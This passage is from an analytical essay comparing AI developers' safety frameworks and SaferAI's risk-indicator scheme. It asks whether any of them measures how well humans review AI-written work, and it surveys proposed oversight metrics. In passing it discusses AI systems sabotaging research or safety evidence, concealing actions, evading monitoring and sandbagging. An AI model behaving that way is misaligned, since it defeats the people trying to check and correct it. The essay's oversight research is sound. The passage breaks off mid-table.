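SaferAI and its collaborators followed this with a much larger attempt. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, modelled nine kinds of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. For each one, they estimated the yearly damage by multiplying four factors:

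damage per year = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

They first estimated each factor for a world in which attackers get no real help from AI, using police reports, case studies and security companies' data. They then examined more than twenty cybersecurity benchmarks as possible KRIs and chose two, Cybench and BountyBench. BountyBench uses real vulnerabilities that companies had paid people to find. Experts estimated how each factor would change as models solved harder tasks. They combined the answers by repeatedly drawing values from the ranges that the experts considered plausible, which produced both an average and a range of possible damage.

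The researchers had difficulty finding experts, and nine of the 43 they approached agreed to take part. Each had to make about 50 estimates for a single scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies, and then revise them after a discussion. According to SaferAI's *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, this took eight weeks and cost $10,000. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five imaginary experts with different backgrounds, and one human expert checked for implausible answers.

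In seven of the nine scenarios, the best AI available in late 2025 increased the expected damage. A model that could solve every task in both benchmarks would increase it further. Depending on the scenario, AI brought in more attackers, made attacks more likely to succeed, or made them more damaging.

Expected damage fell in the other two scenarios, espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies. The simulated experts reasoned that AI tools would hinder skilled attackers. But their ranges were also narrower and more symmetrical than those in the estimates without AI, which by itself lowered the average. The method may therefore have produced part of the decrease.

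The small-company scenario is the only direct check on the simulated experts, because both people and Claude made estimates for it. Claude's probability estimates were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. These differences multiplied, so the two estimates of how much AI increased the total risk could differ by more than a factor of ten. If Claude's estimates were similarly conservative in the other scenarios, most of the nine results are too low, though the human experts could also be wrong.

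Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions, which rules out using them to set a threshold. The models have been more useful for comparisons. The experts' estimates of damage depended much more on BountyBench than on Cybench, probably because BountyBench's tasks are harder and more realistic, so BountyBench looks like the better KRI. Without AI, attackers on small companies failed more often at gaining administrator rights than at moving from one machine to another, but the order reversed with the AI of late 2025. A company deciding where to add defences could use that information even if the total damage were quite uncertain.

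### Would it be better to ask for the total?

In a comment on SaferAI's account, Fabien questioned whether this multiplication improves the estimate. He would describe the AI to cybersecurity experts in detail and ask them directly how much damage they expect in a year. The experts could then allow for effects the models leave out. For example, criminals may launch far more attacks once attacking becomes profitable, and companies that lose enough money will improve their defences. He also argued that if experts agree on the narrow questions but disagree about the total, they must disagree about how to combine the answers, and a model chosen by the organisers hides that disagreement.

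SaferAI replied that its experts found narrow questions easier to reason about, and cited older research in which breaking a question into parts had produced better estimates. It accepted that this improvement might be lost when the parts are combined. But SaferAI wants to know which safeguards deserve the most effort, and a single total would not show where the risk comes from.

Both positions have some merit, because a paired scheme needs two kinds of information. To compare the risk with the tolerance, a developer needs the best available total, and Fabien's objection is strong on that point. To derive a KCI, it also needs to know which step a safeguard interrupts and how often, which a total alone doesn't show. It could ask experts for both and investigate when the answers differ. Few risk models are available yet to compare with such a total. GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled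 Computer Worms*, which models how AI could help attackers develop data-damaging worms, notes that few published models explain how AI's hacking abilities might cause harm.

Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) are not much more encouraging about thresholds in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, a more recent assessment of the whole field. The team includes SaferAI staff and drew on a workshop with 22 experts. They regard benchmarks as evidence that a capability exists, but as poor evidence of how likely or how harmful its use would be. They also warn that a handful of scenarios covers only part of the danger, so the results may be lower bounds. A lower bound can still help a developer choose between two safeguards, but it cannot show that the risk is within the tolerance, because scenarios that nobody modelled could take it over the limit.

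Nobody can yet check the totals against experience, either. SaferAI had not compared its models with records of real attacks when it published its account, and the catastrophes that matter most have not happened. Jackson and colleagues suggest testing the parts instead. A trial might measure how much an AI helps novices with one step of an attack, and researchers could compare the result with the experts' estimate for that step. Cyberattacks are a fairly favourable case for such estimates. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) points out that cybersecurity experts have decades of incident data, while experts on biological weapons must reason mostly about attacks that have never occurred.

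SaferAI defends publishing uncertain numbers by pointing to nuclear power. In 1975, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the first systematic estimate of the probability of severe reactor accidents. Critics attacked it, and the commission partly withdrew its support in 1979. But the study had found that seemingly minor events contributed more to the risk than the dramatic failures regulators had focused on, and the Three Mile Island accident began with such events that same year. Explicit numbers also let critics challenge particular assumptions. This is a good argument for building the models, but a weaker one for relying on a first attempt to decide whether a company may continue training.

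SaferAI's nine models also leave out the KCI side almost entirely. They assume that attackers have unrestricted access to the AI, on the grounds that determined people could get past the safeguards of the time, and they hold the victims' defences constant. In the invented example, they would estimate the 0.4 successful attacks a year but not the 87.5% that safeguards must stop. Murray and colleagues say that one could multiply the result by the probability that an attacker gets access. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) instead proposes a network of linked probabilities that can include safeguards and defences alongside the attackers' capabilities. With either method, the developer would still have to measure how well its safeguards work, for instance by paying skilled testers to attack them and counting how often the testers get through.

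## Do existing schemes measure whether human evaluation keeps pace?

Paid testers can attack a developer's filters and count how often they get through. SaferAI's framework suggests no comparable test for the people who review AI work. Anthropic's policy sets no measured standard for these reviewers, and neither do the versions of OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's frameworks that SaferAI has rated. Some of these documents do take into account how heavily a company relies on AI, though, and Anthropic's comes closest to a paired scheme.

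A full scheme for the engineer who receives 24 code changes a day from AI agents could use the number of changes as the KRI and the share of serious errors she finds as the KCI. It would also need a threshold, such as a minimum share that rises with the number of changes, and a consequence, such as slowing the agents down when her share falls below that minimum.

### Where SaferAI puts human scrutiny

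The KCIs that Campos and colleagues suggest concern security, jailbreaks and how much of a neural network researchers can explain. Their framework covers people's scrutiny of one another separately, under governance, where "oversight" means a board of directors supervising senior managers. A board could do this well without knowing whether the company's engineers understand the code they approve.

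Campos and colleagues have good reasons for wanting this supervision. Managers face deadlines, and employees at every level have an incentive to pass good news upwards, so the people at the top may receive only a small part of what they need to know. Without regular independent checks, a company can quickly end up managing risk only for show. Much the same could happen to the review of AI work. However, the paper's governance section attaches no indicators to this supervision, so a developer could follow that section by appointing auditors and a risk committee without counting how many problems either finds.

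The auditors would test whether safeguards work, including human review if the developer had listed it as a safeguard, but the paper does not require the developer to list it. The glossary defines an audit as a process and a KCI as a measurable target, without connecting the two. The conclusion names several unsolved problems, including risk modelling and finding safeguards that can keep up with more capable models, but not whether human reviewers can keep up.

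KRIs have a similar omission. Campos and colleagues divide them into internal ones, mainly a model's capabilities, and external ones, such as criminals' use of AI. The share of its own work that a developer gives to a model is neither a capability nor a change in the outside world. If a company used the same model to write a tenth of its code in January and nearly all of it in June, the model's test scores would stay the same, but the company's reviewers would go from checking mostly human-written code to mostly AI-written code.

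Under the framework, a developer must halt when it misses a KCI threshold, but this rule can protect human review only if the developer has chosen to measure that review.

### How SaferAI rated twelve companies

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2026) turned SaferAI's framework into 65 criteria and applied them to the safety frameworks of twelve companies. A company gets 0% on a criterion that its safety framework does not mention and 100% if it meets the highest possible standard. The median total was 18%. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere scored lowest, at 8%.

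Risk identification, risk analysis, risk treatment and governance each make up a quarter of the total. The criteria for setting indicators belong to risk analysis. From the published weights, KRI thresholds account for about 4.9% of a company's total score, and KCI thresholds for the same. Showing that each pair keeps the risk within the tolerance counts for another 3.25%, as does a policy of pausing when safeguards fall short. The scores on these four items were:

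| Company | KRI thresholds | KCI thresholds | Justifying the pairs | Policy to pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 33% | 24% | 10% | 50% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 32% | 25% | 50% |
| G42 | 22% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Meta | 33% | 15% | 25% | 50% |
| Google DeepMind | 24% | 38% | 50% | 10% |
| Microsoft | 22% | 11% | 10% | 25% |
| Amazon | 21% | 18% | 25% | 25% |
| xAI | 21% | 21% | 10% | 50% |
| Nvidia | 15% | 6% | 25% | 25% |
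| Magic | 21% | 13% | 10% | 25% |
| Naver | 15% | 4% | 10% | 10% |
| Cohere | 15% | 6% | 0% | 0% |

Google DeepMind's lead on KCIs comes largely from security, where it used RAND's levels. Companies did much worse at setting quantitative thresholds for the safeguards that users encounter. None scored above 10% on this, and none stated, for example, the highest jailbreak success rate it would accept. Human review is therefore one of many safeguards without a quantitative threshold.

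Companies also made stronger commitments to monitor risks than to monitor safeguards. Anthropic scored highest for monitoring its KRIs, at 64%, and tied with OpenAI for the highest score for monitoring KCIs, at 43%. Six companies scored 10% or less for monitoring their KCIs.

None of the 65 criteria covers how well people review AI work. The governance criteria include whether a company has an internal audit function, people who can challenge management, and a strong risk culture, of which staff training is one sign. On those criteria, a company whose reviewers miss half of the serious errors could score as well as one whose reviewers miss none.

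A developer might get some credit for measuring human review under the criterion for assurance processes, which concerns harm from an AI's own actions rather than from human misuse. For instance, it could set a minimum rate at which its staff must detect sabotage by an AI. Eight of the twelve companies scored zero on this criterion. OpenAI scored highest, with 50%, for describing how a safe model and its safeguards should behave, but it did not set measurable thresholds for that behavior.

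A measure of how much work people delegate would fit best under a criterion for risk indicators other than capability, such as criminals' use of AI, better tools and the population that uses a model. This criterion makes up a tenth of the KRI score, or about half a percentage point of the total score. Google DeepMind scored highest on it, with 50%, partly because the company considers "our own progress at accelerating ML R&D" (machine-learning research and development).

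A company could therefore get a perfect score without finding out whether its staff can still judge the work they approve. Stelling and colleagues rated published promises, so a low score does not show that a company neglects the matter. A company may do more than it promises, or less. For example, xAI released Grok 4 without the safety documentation that its framework had led people to expect. The scores also involve judgement, and SaferAI had helped G42, which came third, to write its framework. Stelling and colleagues rated Anthropic's policy from May 2025, which is no longer in force.

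### Signs that AI is doing more of the work

The current version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), has a table of thresholds whose first column is headed "Capability or usage threshold", so a threshold can depend on how AI systems are used as well as on what they can do. One threshold covers AI systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that have at least a moderate ability to pursue goals on their own and conceal what they are doing. Such a system might sabotage the training of its successors, or the evidence the company uses to judge whether they are safe.

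A model could cross this threshold without becoming more capable if the company relied on it more. The threshold is close to a KRI for delegated work, but it lacks a number, and two managers could easily disagree about when a system has become "highly relied on".

Anthropic does use numbers in its threshold for automated research. It would consider the threshold met if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if AI progress at least doubled in speed and automation was a plausible cause. Progress would have to be at least twice as fast as both the rate Anthropic would expect without much help from AI and the fastest rate it has observed, without such help, over three or more generations of models. For example, if more computing power and better methods together normally produce a ninefold improvement in a year, they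 would have to produce about an 81-fold improvement, which is two years' progress in one.

In July 2026 Anthropic clarified that the second condition is not met if progress is steady or slowing, even if it would have been far slower without AI. Suppose a company's models do 90% of its research, but new ideas have become so much harder to find that progress continues at its old pace. The models may not meet the first condition either, because people still do the other 10%. The company could then remain below the threshold even though its staff had nine times as much AI work as human work to judge.

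That is defensible, because Anthropic wants the threshold to detect the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems faster and faster. But it is a poor gauge of how much people have to check. Anthropic acknowledges that it may be sensible to add thresholds that come earlier or are easier to measure, and that trigger lighter requirements. The amount of delegated work would be an obvious candidate.

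OpenAI and Google DeepMind also look mainly at speed. OpenAI's 2025 framework has a threshold at which AI produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time equivalent progress took in 2024, and sustains that pace for several months. Google DeepMind's earlier framework gave doubling the 2020–2024 rate of progress as an example of what would count. Version 3.0, from September 2025, refers only to "substantially accelerating" progress compared with historical rates. Stelling and colleagues lowered the framework's score for this and similar changes.

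The safeguards in OpenAI's framework may also depend on the scale of use. According to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an analysis of the 2025 text, a model with High hacking ability probably needs safeguards against its own misbehaviour once OpenAI uses it internally on a large scale. The analyst wrote "probably", which suggests that the rule was hard to interpret.

Outsiders have had little chance to check the speed threshold. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* notes that OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 named outside evaluators for biology, hacking and sandbagging (a model deliberately underperforming on tests), but none for self-improvement. It argues that independent bodies should decide whether a model has crossed the line, because the company has a commercial interest in the answer. Independent decisions would make the KRI more trustworthy,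 but the KRI would still measure the pace of research rather than the burden on reviewers.

### How developers check that work

Anthropic's policy lists code review as a likely safeguard against sabotage, but it does not state what share of changes people should review or how many problems they should find. Anthropic's non-binding security plans from October 2024 list mandatory code review under access control for model weights, next to a rule that more than one person must authorise certain actions. A second reviewer can prevent a colleague from acting alone even if the reviewer does not fully understand the code.

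The company's more ambitious plan is to have "eyes on everything" in its AI development by collecting logs of every critical activity and using AI to search them for security threats, suspicious behaviour by people or AI systems, and training that departs from its published principles for its models. This could catch a lot that human reviewers would miss. A natural indicator would be the share of critical activities logged, but even 100% would show only that records exist and that an AI has examined them. The log could be complete even if an engineer had approved a change she couldn't follow.

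Anthropic recognizes that by the time AI can automate research, it may also be doing much of the analysis behind the company's risk assessments, and it may be good at deception. The company therefore wants such assessments to meet very high standards of evidence and to consider whether AI systems have manipulated that evidence. However, the policy has no measure of how well anyone can judge whether an assessment meets those standards.

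At least 200 employees receive the unredacted version of each Risk Report, in which Anthropic sets out the dangers of its models and the state of its safeguards. Outside experts must review a report if it covers a model past the automated research threshold and the public version omits information important for judging the risk. The reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic, and they publish their view of its reasoning, normally within 30 days. This is serious human evaluation, but the reviewers examine Anthropic's written case and may have no way to tell how carefully its staff checked the thousands of experiments and code changes behind that case.

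Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework has two levels of "instrumental reasoning", which roughly means a model working out how to achieve a goal, including by evading human control. As Stelling and colleagues describe it, part of the safety argument is that the model cannot do this effectively in ways that nobody can monitor. That concerns whether people, or their tools, can still follow what a model is doing. But Google DeepMind calls these levels exploratory and has not set a limit on the risk it would accept from them.

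OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes work to strengthen monitoring, alignment and containment at every stage of training. Better monitoring could leave fewer problems for people to find, but tracking how many of the remaining problems they find would require a separate measurement.

### What happens at the threshold

If Anthropic delegates large-scale, fully autonomous research to an internal model, it must cover that model in its next Risk Report, which it publishes every three to six months. It must also publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research than any model it has already analysed in public. Neither rule requires the company to slow the model down or assign more reviewers.

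Anthropic has promised to delay a model only in two competitive situations. In the first, it has or will soon have a model past the automated research threshold, and it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It must then make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk, and it will delay development and deployment until it can, or until it no longer thinks it has a significant lead. In the second, every competitor with such a model has strong safeguards. Anthropic will then match those safeguards, delaying if necessary. It may pause in other situations, but it has not promised to.

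In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi calls the policy "a plan of action, not a set of commitments" and finds it especially inadequate on automated research. Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, defends it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, partly because he felt some of the old requirements were distorting Anthropic's safety work. GovAI thinks it is better, on balance, to be honest about constraints than to keep commitments that a company won't follow. That argument is fair when applied to pausing alone while competitors continue, but it is weaker for human review, because a company can add reviewers or hold back some of its agents' work without stopping development.

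Of the other two developers, OpenAI scored 50% for its pause policy in SaferAI's ratings, because of its rule for the Critical level, and Google DeepMind scored 10%. Both policies base a pause on what a model can do, so neither company would have to pause because its reviewers had fallen behind.

Governments have started to give these documents legal force. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework that also covers models they use internally, and it allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of that framework. Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what would count as a violation. If a framework makes no measurable commitments about human review, there would be little basis for finding that a developer had violated it in that area.

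Under the EU's AI Act, by contrast, developers of the most powerful general-purpose models can show that they comply by signing a Code of Practice, which requires them to give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets specified criteria. OpenAI (2026) published a separate *Frontier Governance Framework* in May to explain how its practices fit the Code and the Californian law. Regulators who set the criteria could ask for a measure of human review even if no company had volunteered one. Stelling and colleagues consider some of the Code's provisions similar to their own criteria, which do not include such a measure, but they leave a full comparison to future work.

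### Why nobody measures it

The risk models are probably much of the reason. SaferAI's nine published models all describe criminals or states using AI to attack someone. In these models, the safeguards stand between the attacker and the AI, and an employee who approves faulty code plays no part. Human review would enter the calculation only if a developer modelled a different route to harm, in which an AI makes a mistake or sabotages something, a reviewer misses it, and the company builds on the result. The developer would then have to estimate the chance that the reviewer misses it.

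Stelling and colleagues found that safeguards against losing control of an AI were the weakest part of companies' plans for treating risks, with a median score of 6%. Companies tended to describe research they hoped to do. They may be honestly reflecting how little anyone knows, but their plans leave few places for an indicator of human review.

Capability is also easier to test. A developer can run a model through the same set of tasks as often as it likes. Testing reviewers takes up the time of busy people, and the result may apply only to that team and that kind of work. Similarly, Anthropic says it currently evaluates automation only in AI research, and not in fields such as energy or weapons development, partly because AI research is easier to assess.

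Anthropic has struggled even to define and assess its thresholds for AI research. In February 2026 it wrote that it was becoming difficult to rule out that its models had crossed the earlier threshold, and that the assessments were more subjective than it would like. It then revised its definition of the new threshold, a doubling in the pace of progress, in April and again in July. Given this difficulty, it may be reluctant to define what counts as an adequate understanding of a code change.

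The third reason is that companies treat oversight as a procedure. Procedures are easy to copy from banks or airlines and easy to verify, since anyone can check whether a committee exists. A company that combined the best practices of all twelve companies in SaferAI's ratings would score 75% for governance but only 39% for risk analysis. Anthropic pays for an outside review of its policy about once a year, which checks whether the company followed its main procedures, not whether the outcomes were good. HSE rejected measuring procedures in place of outcomes when it chose its indicator for emergencies.

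The frameworks may also omit this measure simply because they are about catastrophes, and most bad code does not cause one. Anthropic deliberately keeps its policy narrow and deals with other harms elsewhere, so there is no reason to expect a general standard for code review in it. But the policy's scope does include sabotage of AI development and the evidence that a new model is safe, so it should cover the quality of human review for at least those two kinds of work.

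### Could a KCI cover human review?

SaferAI could fairly answer that its framework already allows for all this. Human review is a safeguard, so any measure of how well it works is a KCI as Campos and colleagues define the term, whether or not they give an example. The amount of delegated work can be a KRI if it is a proxy for risk. A developer could add both to its risk register, with a senior manager responsible for them, without changing the framework.

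This reply is correct, so nobody needs to invent a new theory of risk management. The omission is in the risk models and examples, which companies can add to. Anthropic's policy also leaves room for additions, because it now calls for a convincing argument rather than a fixed list of controls, and a company could include its reviewers' test results in that argument.

But a definition doesn't guarantee that a good measure exists. The developer would still have to find a proxy that worsens as human evaluation does, and then work out how much review is enough. Campos and colleagues consider the second step very hard even for hacking, where experts have years of data on attacks.

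The developer would also have to change what triggers the requirement. If a KCI threshold applies only when a model reaches a certain score, giving the same model ten times as much work will not trigger it. The KRI would have to include the volume or difficulty of the work, which people can increase without training a new model.

Finally, a KCI can combine several safeguards in one number, which could hide a decline in human evaluation. Suppose reviewers find 60% of the serious errors in AI-written code, and an automated checker then finds 80% of those they miss. Together, the reviewers and the checker find 92% (1 − 0.4 × 0.2). A year later, the reviewers are overwhelmed and find only 20%, but the company has improved the checker, which now finds 90% of the rest, so the total is still 92% (1 − 0.8 × 0.1).

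SaferAI's framework would accept this outcome, because its purpose is to keep risk within the tolerance, regardless of who or what finds the errors. But the company now depends much more on the checker and has fewer people who could tell if it stopped working. If the checker is an AI system, it may make the same mistakes as the system that wrote the code or, in the case that worries Anthropic, help conceal them. A company that wants people to remain able to evaluate AI work therefore needs a separate indicator of that ability, with its own minimum.

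### The schemes compared

The last three rows describe Anthropic's July 2026 policy, OpenAI's April 2025 framework and version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework, from September 2025. The Google DeepMind row is based on Stelling and colleagues' description.

| Scheme | Risk indicator for delegated work | Control indicator for human evaluation | Nearest threshold | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
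| Campos and colleagues | Possible, but not suggested | Possible, but not suggested | None for human review | Halt development if a required KCI threshold is missed |
| Stelling and colleagues | Could earn a little credit | No criterion | None for human review | Credit for a policy to pause |
| Anthropic | Heavy reliance on AI, in words; pace of AI progress | Code review, without a measure | AI progress at twice the normal rate | Disclosure; delay in some competitive situations |
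| OpenAI | Pace of AI progress; possibly scale of internal use | Desired safeguards, in words | A new generation of models in a fifth of the time | Halt until safeguards are adequate |
| Google DeepMind | Pace of AI progress, including its own | Whether monitoring is still possible, in words | "Substantially" faster progress | Weak commitment to pause |

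## What could be measured to show that human evaluation is falling behind?

None of these schemes measures how well people review AI work, but in 2026 two groups of researchers suggested what a company could track. In March, Chan and colleagues proposed 14 metrics of how far AI has automated AI research and what effects this has. Six are useful here, and the other eight mostly concern AI's capabilities and misbehaviour, staff numbers and opinions, and spending on computing power. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, October 2026) added five proxies for how much attention people pay to the work AI agents hand back.

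### Oversight needed and oversight provided

Chan and colleagues distinguish three quantities. *Oversight demand* is the amount of oversight the research process needs. *Oversight capacity* is the ability to provide it, which takes expertise, working hours and tools. *Achieved oversight* is the amount that takes place. The oversight gap is demand minus achieved oversight, so a company with plenty of capacity can still have a large gap if its experts are busy with other work.

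The engineer who receives 24 code changes a day has time to read six properly. If every change needs a proper reading, demand is 24 and her capacity is six. On a day when meetings take up half of her reviewing time, she reads three, and the gap between demand and completed reviews is 21. A second engineer would double the capacity, but the gap would shrink only if the company let both engineers spend the time on reviews.

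Automation can move each quantity in either direction:

| Quantity | How automation could narrow the gap | How automation could widen the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Demand | AI makes fewer errors than people did | AI makes more errors, produces more work to check, or raises the stakes of each decision |
| Capacity | AI helps to build better checking tools, and its logs make its work easier to audit | Results become harder to understand, or the company employs fewer researchers |
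| Achieved oversight | Software monitors agents continuously, and staff spend the time they save on checking | Staff give agents instructions without supervising them, or check carelessly under time pressure |

When AI agents take over work from people, the number of errors reviewers have to find can rise or fall, depending on how many changes the agents make and how many of those contain errors. Suppose people make 100 changes a month and 10% contain an error, so reviewers have ten errors to find. AI agents then take over, and only 4% of their changes contain an error. If the agents make 200 changes a month, reviewers have eight errors to find. If they make 500, reviewers have 20 errors to find and five times as much to read as when people made the changes.

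If AI speeds up research, a decision to train the next model could produce a much larger jump in capability than it would today, so people would need to examine that decision more closely. Chan and colleagues also consider oversight by society. If a company needed far fewer researchers, a handful of people could decide to build a dangerous capability with few colleagues able to object. The people deciding might understand their own work perfectly, so tests of their understanding would not reveal this lack of oversight.

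A shortage of reviewers can slow work without producing a gap. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review had become the constraint at Anthropic as its models wrote more code. A gap would open only if the company began to accept changes without waiting for review.

### Defects that reviewers find and miss

The most direct measure of human review among the 14 is what Chan and colleagues call an oversight effectiveness retrospective. A company takes a random sample of AI outputs, such as code changes and analyses of experimental data. For each, it records whether a person reviewed it, what kind of review they did, and how much AI helped. It also records every defect found, how serious it was, and whether somebody found it during the review, between the review and production, or once the output was in use. The company then reports the share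 of outputs with defects and how long the defects took to find.

It could also use the same records to calculate review coverage (the share of AI outputs that a person reviews) and the catch rate (the share of defects in reviewed outputs that the reviewers find).

Chan and colleagues would read a rise in defects as a sign that the oversight gap is growing. If the company reviewed as thoroughly as before, the rise could also mean that AI work now needs more oversight. But the number of defects reaching production can stay steady even as reviewers catch a smaller share of them. Suppose 20 of every 100 changes contain a defect and reviewers find 15, so five reach production. If a better model then produces only ten defective changes per hundred and reviewers find five, five still reach production, but the catch rate has fallen from 75% to 50%.

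The catch rate also depends on the company's later checks, because the company can count only the defects it finds. If reviewers find 15 defects and five more turn up later, the catch rate appears to be 75%. If the company cuts back on testing and only one more turns up, it appears to be 94%, although the reviewers have not improved. Recent work will also tend to look better than older work, since its defects have had less time to emerge. A company can correct for this by counting the defects found within a fixed period, such as six months after approval. Chan and colleagues also warn that existing checks may be better at catching human errors than AI ones, which is harder to correct for.

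Comparing reviewed work with unreviewed work can also mislead. If a company sends its most dangerous or complicated changes to human reviewers, those changes may have more defects than unreviewed ones, and a reader could wrongly conclude that review does harm.

Chan and colleagues expect this metric to take more effort than any other they recommend for tracking oversight. The company has to know which parts of an output AI wrote, and many outputs mix AI and human work. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, has proposed a standard for labelling AI-written code. Someone must also decide what counts as a defect. This is fairly easy for code, but experts may disagree about a scientific paper or discover its flaws long after publication.

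### Time, decisions and permissions

Records of how researchers spend their time would require less judgement. AI software on each researcher's computer would classify on-screen activity, such as designing an experiment, instructing a coding agent or reviewing the agent's output. The company would report the mean and median share of time spent on each activity. According to Chan and colleagues, a shift from doing research to directing and checking AI would be strong evidence of automation, and time spent checking measures how much oversight people perform. If the mean for checking is well above the median, a few people are probably doing most of it.

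The share of time spent on review means little unless it is divided by the amount of work. The engineer's share stays the same after the agents arrive, although she has four times as many changes to review. Time per change is also ambiguous, since it may fall because she is skimming, because the changes are simpler, or because a good tool shows her where to look. The software also can't detect how hard she is concentrating or record the problem she solves on the walk home. The company would have to write the software and address employees' privacy concerns, though Chan and colleagues expect tracking to become much easier as AI automates it.

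Because hours of review do not measure how much depends on the work, Chan and colleagues suggest a survey on AI's role in high-stakes decisions, such as whether to launch a training run, how to divide computing power among teams, or whether to release a model. The people who made the decision would report whether AI had proposed the options, supplied the analysis, drafted the memo, or raised a concern that changed the outcome. They would also report whether they had adopted the AI's recommendation largely unchanged, how crucial the AI had been, and how they had overseen it. A company could add these questions to the process managers already use to approve training runs.

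If AI plays a larger part in such decisions, its mistakes can do more damage, so it needs more oversight. The question about how people oversaw the AI helps show whether they provided enough. The other answers can be hard to interpret. Managers might adopt more recommendations unchanged because the recommendations are good, or because nobody feels able to challenge them. Managers might also understate AI's role to protect their reputations. The survey would not measure whether the decisions were good.

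A survey about decisions could have the same weaknesses as an earlier survey about Anthropic staff's use of the company's model. Anthropic cited that survey in the section on AI research in its February 2026 Risk Report. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the section and concluded that the survey results provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. Its reasons included the sample size, the wording and level of detail of the questions, and its own earlier research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys.

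A list of what AI may do without approval takes less work to produce. For each kind of action, such as changing production code, starting a training run or opening sensitive data, the company records how much human review it requires and any important exceptions. It has to make these choices anyway when it gives agents access to its systems, so most of the work is collecting them from different teams and keeping the list up to date. If the company removes an approval step, agents can do more without anyone checking, so the need for oversight may rise, though it may not if the agents are very reliable at that task.

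The list describes the company's rules, which its staff may not follow. A manager might grant exceptions freely or approve every request within seconds. The entries can also be too broad. For example, permission to change code could cover both a spelling correction and a rewrite of the program that monitors the agents.

### Whether people still improve the work

An experiment can test whether people add anything to what AI does alone. Chan and colleagues suggest giving the same research tasks to AI systems, to people, and to teams of both, then comparing the results. If the person on a team mainly checks and corrects the AI, and the team does better than the AI alone, then human oversight still improves the work. The comparison doesn't measure the effect of oversight if the person and the AI just do different parts of the task.

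It is harder to interpret a shrinking lead, because a better AI leaves fewer failures to correct. One way to allow for this is to calculate the share of the AI's failures that the person put right:

share put right = (team's success rate − AI's success rate) ÷ (100% − AI's success rate)

One possible measure is the share of an AI's failures that a human checker corrects. If an AI succeeds at 70% of tasks alone and 85% with a checker, the checker has corrected half of its failures (15 ÷ 30). Suppose a later model succeeds at 90% alone. If it reaches 95% with the checker, the gain has shrunk from 15 points to five, but the checker still corrects half of the failures. If it reaches only 92%, the checker corrects a fifth of them, which suggests that people are falling behind. The share is a net figure, since a checker may also spoil some correct answers.

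These experiments are expensive because the participants need to be skilled at AI research. The participants may also differ each time, so a change in the results may reflect who took part. The choice of tasks also affects the results, since vague problems that take a long time tend to favour mixed teams, while well-defined ones tend to favour AI working alone. Someone also has to know which answers are right, so the experiments will be least useful for work that nobody can judge.

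Chan and colleagues also propose testing a company's detection systems by instructing an AI to subvert research in a controlled setting and counting how often the systems catch it.

### Five signs of attention

Bodkin and colleagues wanted proxies that would show when people were paying less attention. They argue that the volume of AI work could overwhelm reviewers long before the work becomes too difficult for experts. The proxies would help auditors decide which work to examine in a comprehension audit, an independent oral examination of whether the people responsible for a piece of AI-assisted work understand it.

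| Proxy | What auditors would look at |
|---|---|
| Specification | How concrete people's instructions are, and how people preserve or change them |
| Interaction depth | How much people question, investigate and redirect what agents do |
| Inspection | How often and for how long people look at what agents produce |
| Documentation | How complete and accurate the documentation is, and how much people revise it |
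| Review | How often people review agents' code, how soon they do it, and how much they comment |

The first four proxies come from transcripts, which are logs of what staff and agents wrote to each other. Review figures come from records that software teams already keep, and have the most research behind them. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 2013 study in which reviewers named understanding the change as their main challenge, and a 2014 study of three software projects in which participation in reviews predicted how many defects appeared after release. Both studies predate AI coding agents. The other proxies would become more important if AI companies replaced code review with other ways of understanding the work.

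Each proxy can give a good reading even when people aren't evaluating the AI's work. An AI may have written the precise instructions. An engineer may send an agent 20 messages because she is probing its reasoning, or because the program keeps crashing and she keeps asking the agent to try again. Documentation may be complete and accurate even if nobody at the company has read it, which is presumably why that proxy includes how much people revise it.

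Bodkin and colleagues warn that stable values are not evidence of good comprehension, and that a change does not prove comprehension is poor. They illustrate the first point with a fictional case that they generated with Claude and edited. In it, a five-person team builds software that runs many versions of a training experiment, scores the resulting models and automatically passes the best one to other teams. AI agents write about 70% of the code. The automated tests pass, someone reviews every change, and the reviews take no longer than usual.

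An auditor asks what happens to a run that stops early, and the team's leader answers that the software leaves it out of the ranking. The software actually fills in the missing scores with the median of the completed runs, so a run that stopped early could outrank runs that finished. Nobody at the meeting knows whether this has ever happened.

While this gap in understanding grew, review coverage and speed showed no problem, but review comments per line fell. The auditors in the story chose the team after noticing that drop and a tripling of its output, so Bodkin and colleagues are not quite right that every process metric was healthy. The case is invented, so it can't show how often this would happen in practice. To find out, the researchers suggest comparing the proxies with real audit results. They report that most of the proxies require a company's internal data and that nobody has piloted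 them.

### Risk or control, leading or lagging

Neither paper sorts its measures into KRIs and KCIs. In the table below, KRIs measure how much AI does, how much depends on it and how often it fails, while KCIs measure how well people check it. A measure is "leading" if it can warn before harm occurs.

| | Leading | Lagging |
|---|---|---|
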